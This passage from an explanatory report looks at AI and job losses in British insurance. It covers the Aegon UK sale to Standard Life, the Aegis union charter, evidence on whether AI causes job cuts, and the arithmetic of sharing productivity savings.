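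The sale should complete around the end of December, and Standard Life said on 30 November that it was on track, according to Professional Pensions' *Standard Life eyes pensions profits of £1bn by 2032* (2026). Aegon UK's staff are weeks away from having a new owner, just as the period Aegis set aside for talks with employers is ending. If Aegon UK's present managers accepted the charter now, Standard Life would have to keep their promises.

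Aegon's chief executive, Lard Friese, called Standard Life "a good home for our employees", and Standard Life's Andy Briggs looked forward to welcoming everyone at Aegon UK, but neither promised in these remarks to keep jobs. Aegon's announcement gives no figure for cost savings or redundancies and does not mention the union. Standard Life's target of £1 billion in operating profit from pensions and savings by 2032 relies partly on the acquisition. Some of that profit could come from growth, but the combined business would also have two sets of administrators, IT staff and compliance teams, and both Aviva and Ageas looked for savings in such areas.

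Aegon will keep its British asset management business, so Aegis's members there would stay with Aegon while their colleagues moved to Standard Life. The union's position in the part being sold should be safe at first. If Standard Life buys the company's shares, as is usual in a sale like this, the staff keep the same legal employer and the recognition agreement remains in place, but the TUPE duty to consult on a transfer would not apply. The union could lose recognition later if Standard Life moves staff into its own companies. Recognition follows them only if they keep a distinct identity as a group, and a pensions team split among Standard Life's existing departments probably would not.

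The charter's clauses on jobs and consultation apply only when AI is involved, so the employer's explanation for job losses could decide whether they applied. Suppose Standard Life put both companies' customers on one computer system, gave routine letters to an AI tool and then closed 100 administrative posts. It could honestly attribute all 100 closures to the merger. Under redundancy law, the law firm Clyde & Co explains in *AI-driven transformation and workforce restructuring in the UK* (2026), AI-driven change leaves the legal framework for restructuring as it was, so the employer's explanation would not affect its duty to consult. Aegis could remove this difference between the charter and the law by extending clause 2 to any reorganisation that introduces new technology.

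### Why a mention of AI proves little

The most direct attribution of job losses to AI comes from outside Britain. OECD's *Allianz to Cut Up to 1,800 Jobs Due to AI Automation* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, a division of the German insurer Allianz, will cut 1,500–1,800 jobs across Europe as AI takes over customer service and claims work. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of what the company said.

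Even a clear statement from a chief executive would not establish that AI caused a job cut. AI caused the cut only if the jobs would otherwise have survived, and nobody outside the company can observe that. The home insurer in the earlier examples might close 60 of its 600 posts and credit its claims software. If it would have closed 40 of them anyway because it had lost customers, the software accounts for 20.

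Companies also have reasons to favour one explanation for job losses over another. Investors tend to prefer hearing that an insurer has become more efficient than that it has lost business or overpaid for a rival. With customers and staff, insurers may have reason to play down automation, since few people want to hear that a machine will judge their claim. "Automation" is also a vague term that covers both an online form from 2010 and a newly launched AI agent.

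Some employers may cut jobs before AI can do the work. *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) found that cuts were intensifying while it was still unclear whether insurers were getting the results they expected from investing the savings in technology. An insurer that dismisses 50 people to pay for software has, in one sense, cut jobs because of AI, though the software has not yet replaced anybody. If the software does less than expected, the remaining staff will have to absorb the work, as Commonwealth Bank's phone staff did before the bank reversed its cuts.

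A union could get better evidence of whether AI caused job losses by asking how many claims the team handled before and after the software arrived, how many the software settled alone, and how many went to an outside firm. If claims per handler rose and outsourcing did not, AI would be a likely cause. The employer has these numbers, but the charter includes no request for them.

### What employment figures show so far

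More than a million people work in British finance and insurance. The 6,500 announced cuts, spread over about four years, amount to less than 0.2% of those jobs a year. National employment figures for the industry could therefore hold steady while a town with a large claims centre lost hundreds of jobs.

The Office for National Statistics publishes job and vacancy figures for finance and insurance, but they do not show why employers stopped hiring. A fall in vacancies might come from AI, from mergers, or from the April 2025 rise in employers' national insurance, which made each new recruit more expensive. To separate these causes, researchers usually compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with those that are not.

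Similar studies in other countries have found more change in hiring than in overall employment. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

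The gap for young workers is hard to discount because it appears in two very different labour markets, but AI may not explain all of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then slowed their hiring, perhaps most of all in office jobs exposed to AI. Neither study is specifically about insurance. French employers also have more reason than British ones to adjust through hiring, because French law makes it harder to dismiss permanent staff.

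If British insurers behave in the same way, most of Aegis's present members face less risk than the survey of their fears suggests, and the greater risk falls on the people who would have joined them. A claims team that loses six people a year and hires three will shrink without redundancies, and the union's membership would shrink too.

### Four ways to use a 10% saving

Aegis also wants workers to share in any savings from AI, but clause 7 of the charter leaves open how. In a hypothetical team, 100 claims handlers each work 35 hours a week for £30,000 a year, and together they handle 100,000 claims a year. National insurance and pension contributions bring the cost of each handler to about £36,000, or £3.6 million for the team. A new AI tool costs £60,000 a year and lets them do the same work, equally well, in 10% fewer hours.

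| Use of the saving | Jobs | Weekly hours | Salary | Claims a year | Yearly effect on the employer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 90 | 35 | £30,000 | 100,000 | £300,000 lower |
| Shorter hours | 100 | 31.5 | £30,000 | 100,000 | £60,000 higher |
| Higher pay | 90 | 35 | About £32,700 | 100,000 | No change |
| More output | 100 | 35 | £30,000 | About 111,000 | £60,000 higher, before any extra income |

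Cutting ten jobs saves £360,000, or £300,000 after paying for the tool. Redundancy payments would reduce this in the first year.

With shorter hours, everyone gets half a day off each week at the same pay. The employer saves nothing and still has to buy the tool, so it would probably refuse unless the shorter week helped it to recruit or to keep experienced staff.

A tool that saves time does not by itself produce money for higher pay. If all 100 people stay, work the same hours and handle the same number of claims, the wage bill is unchanged. The pay rise of about 9% in the table is possible only because ten colleagues have gone. Unless the business is growing, a union that asks for a share of the savings in cash may therefore be asking for a share of the money saved by cutting jobs.

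Growth is the easiest answer for everyone, and the one Aviva's managers describe. But the team can handle 11% more claims only if the insurer sells more policies, which in a mature market usually means taking customers from a rival that also employs claims handlers. The insurer could instead use the spare 350 hours a week for longer calls with people whose homes have flooded. Customers would benefit, though the gain might never appear in the accounts.

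A mixture is possible too. If five people left in the normal way and the employer did not replace them, the other 95 could work about 33 hours a week for the same salary, and the employer would still be £120,000 better off. Nobody would be dismissed, but there would be five fewer jobs for other people to fill.

Savings in real offices are rarely this tidy. NatWest's relationship managers cut the time they spent taking meeting notes by 72.5%, but that saves 10% of their working week only if notes used to take up about 14% of it. Minutes saved between phone calls are also hard to turn into a free afternoon or a smaller team.

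### Who has a claim on the gains

Owners pay for the tool and lose the money if it fails. The handlers' wages don't fall when a £5 million system turns out to be useless, so owners can fairly question whether wages should rise when it works. If workers shared the gains from successful projects but not the losses from failed ones, owners would find some worthwhile projects too risky to fund.

But workers bear risks as well. They may lose their jobs if the tool succeeds, and they usually have to clear the backlog if it fails. They also supply much of the knowledge that makes the tool useful, by correcting its mistakes and showing the supplier which cases it gets wrong. These contributions justify some reward, but do not determine how large it should be.

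Customers may receive much of the gain whatever the two sides agree. When insurers compete hard, a company that can handle claims more cheaply tends to lower its prices, and its rivals follow. Insurance Times cited a forecast by the accountants EY that British home insurance would return to losses in 2026. A loss-making insurer might save £300,000 on claims handling and still have no profit to share, because the saving would only reduce its loss.

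In their statements, the companies mostly mention benefits to customers and shareholders. Aviva's chief executive, Amanda Blanc, said in August that AI offered a chance to serve customers better and "drive even more value for our shareholders". Ageas spoke of "keeping prices fair". L&G did mention its staff when it announced the Copilot deal, promising them less paperwork. Aegon will use the cash from selling its British business to reduce debt and buy back shares.

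Aegis has not named any finance employer that has agreed to share savings from AI with its staff. Among the European agreements, the Belgian talks linking AI training to industry funds come closest. They direct some money towards workers, but for training rather than pay or time off.

Measurement would be the main obstacle to going further, because an employer could say that a tool had saved little, or that the savings came from a merger. One solution would be to agree a share before the purchase, based on the forecast in the employer's business case, and check the actual savings after a year. If the home insurer had told its board to expect savings of £300,000, the union could ask for a third of whatever the check confirmed, which would be £100,000 if the forecast was right. The union would also have to decide whether the money should go to the claims team or to the whole company. Giving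 it to the team would reward the people who made the tool work, but colleagues in departments that AI can't help would get nothing.
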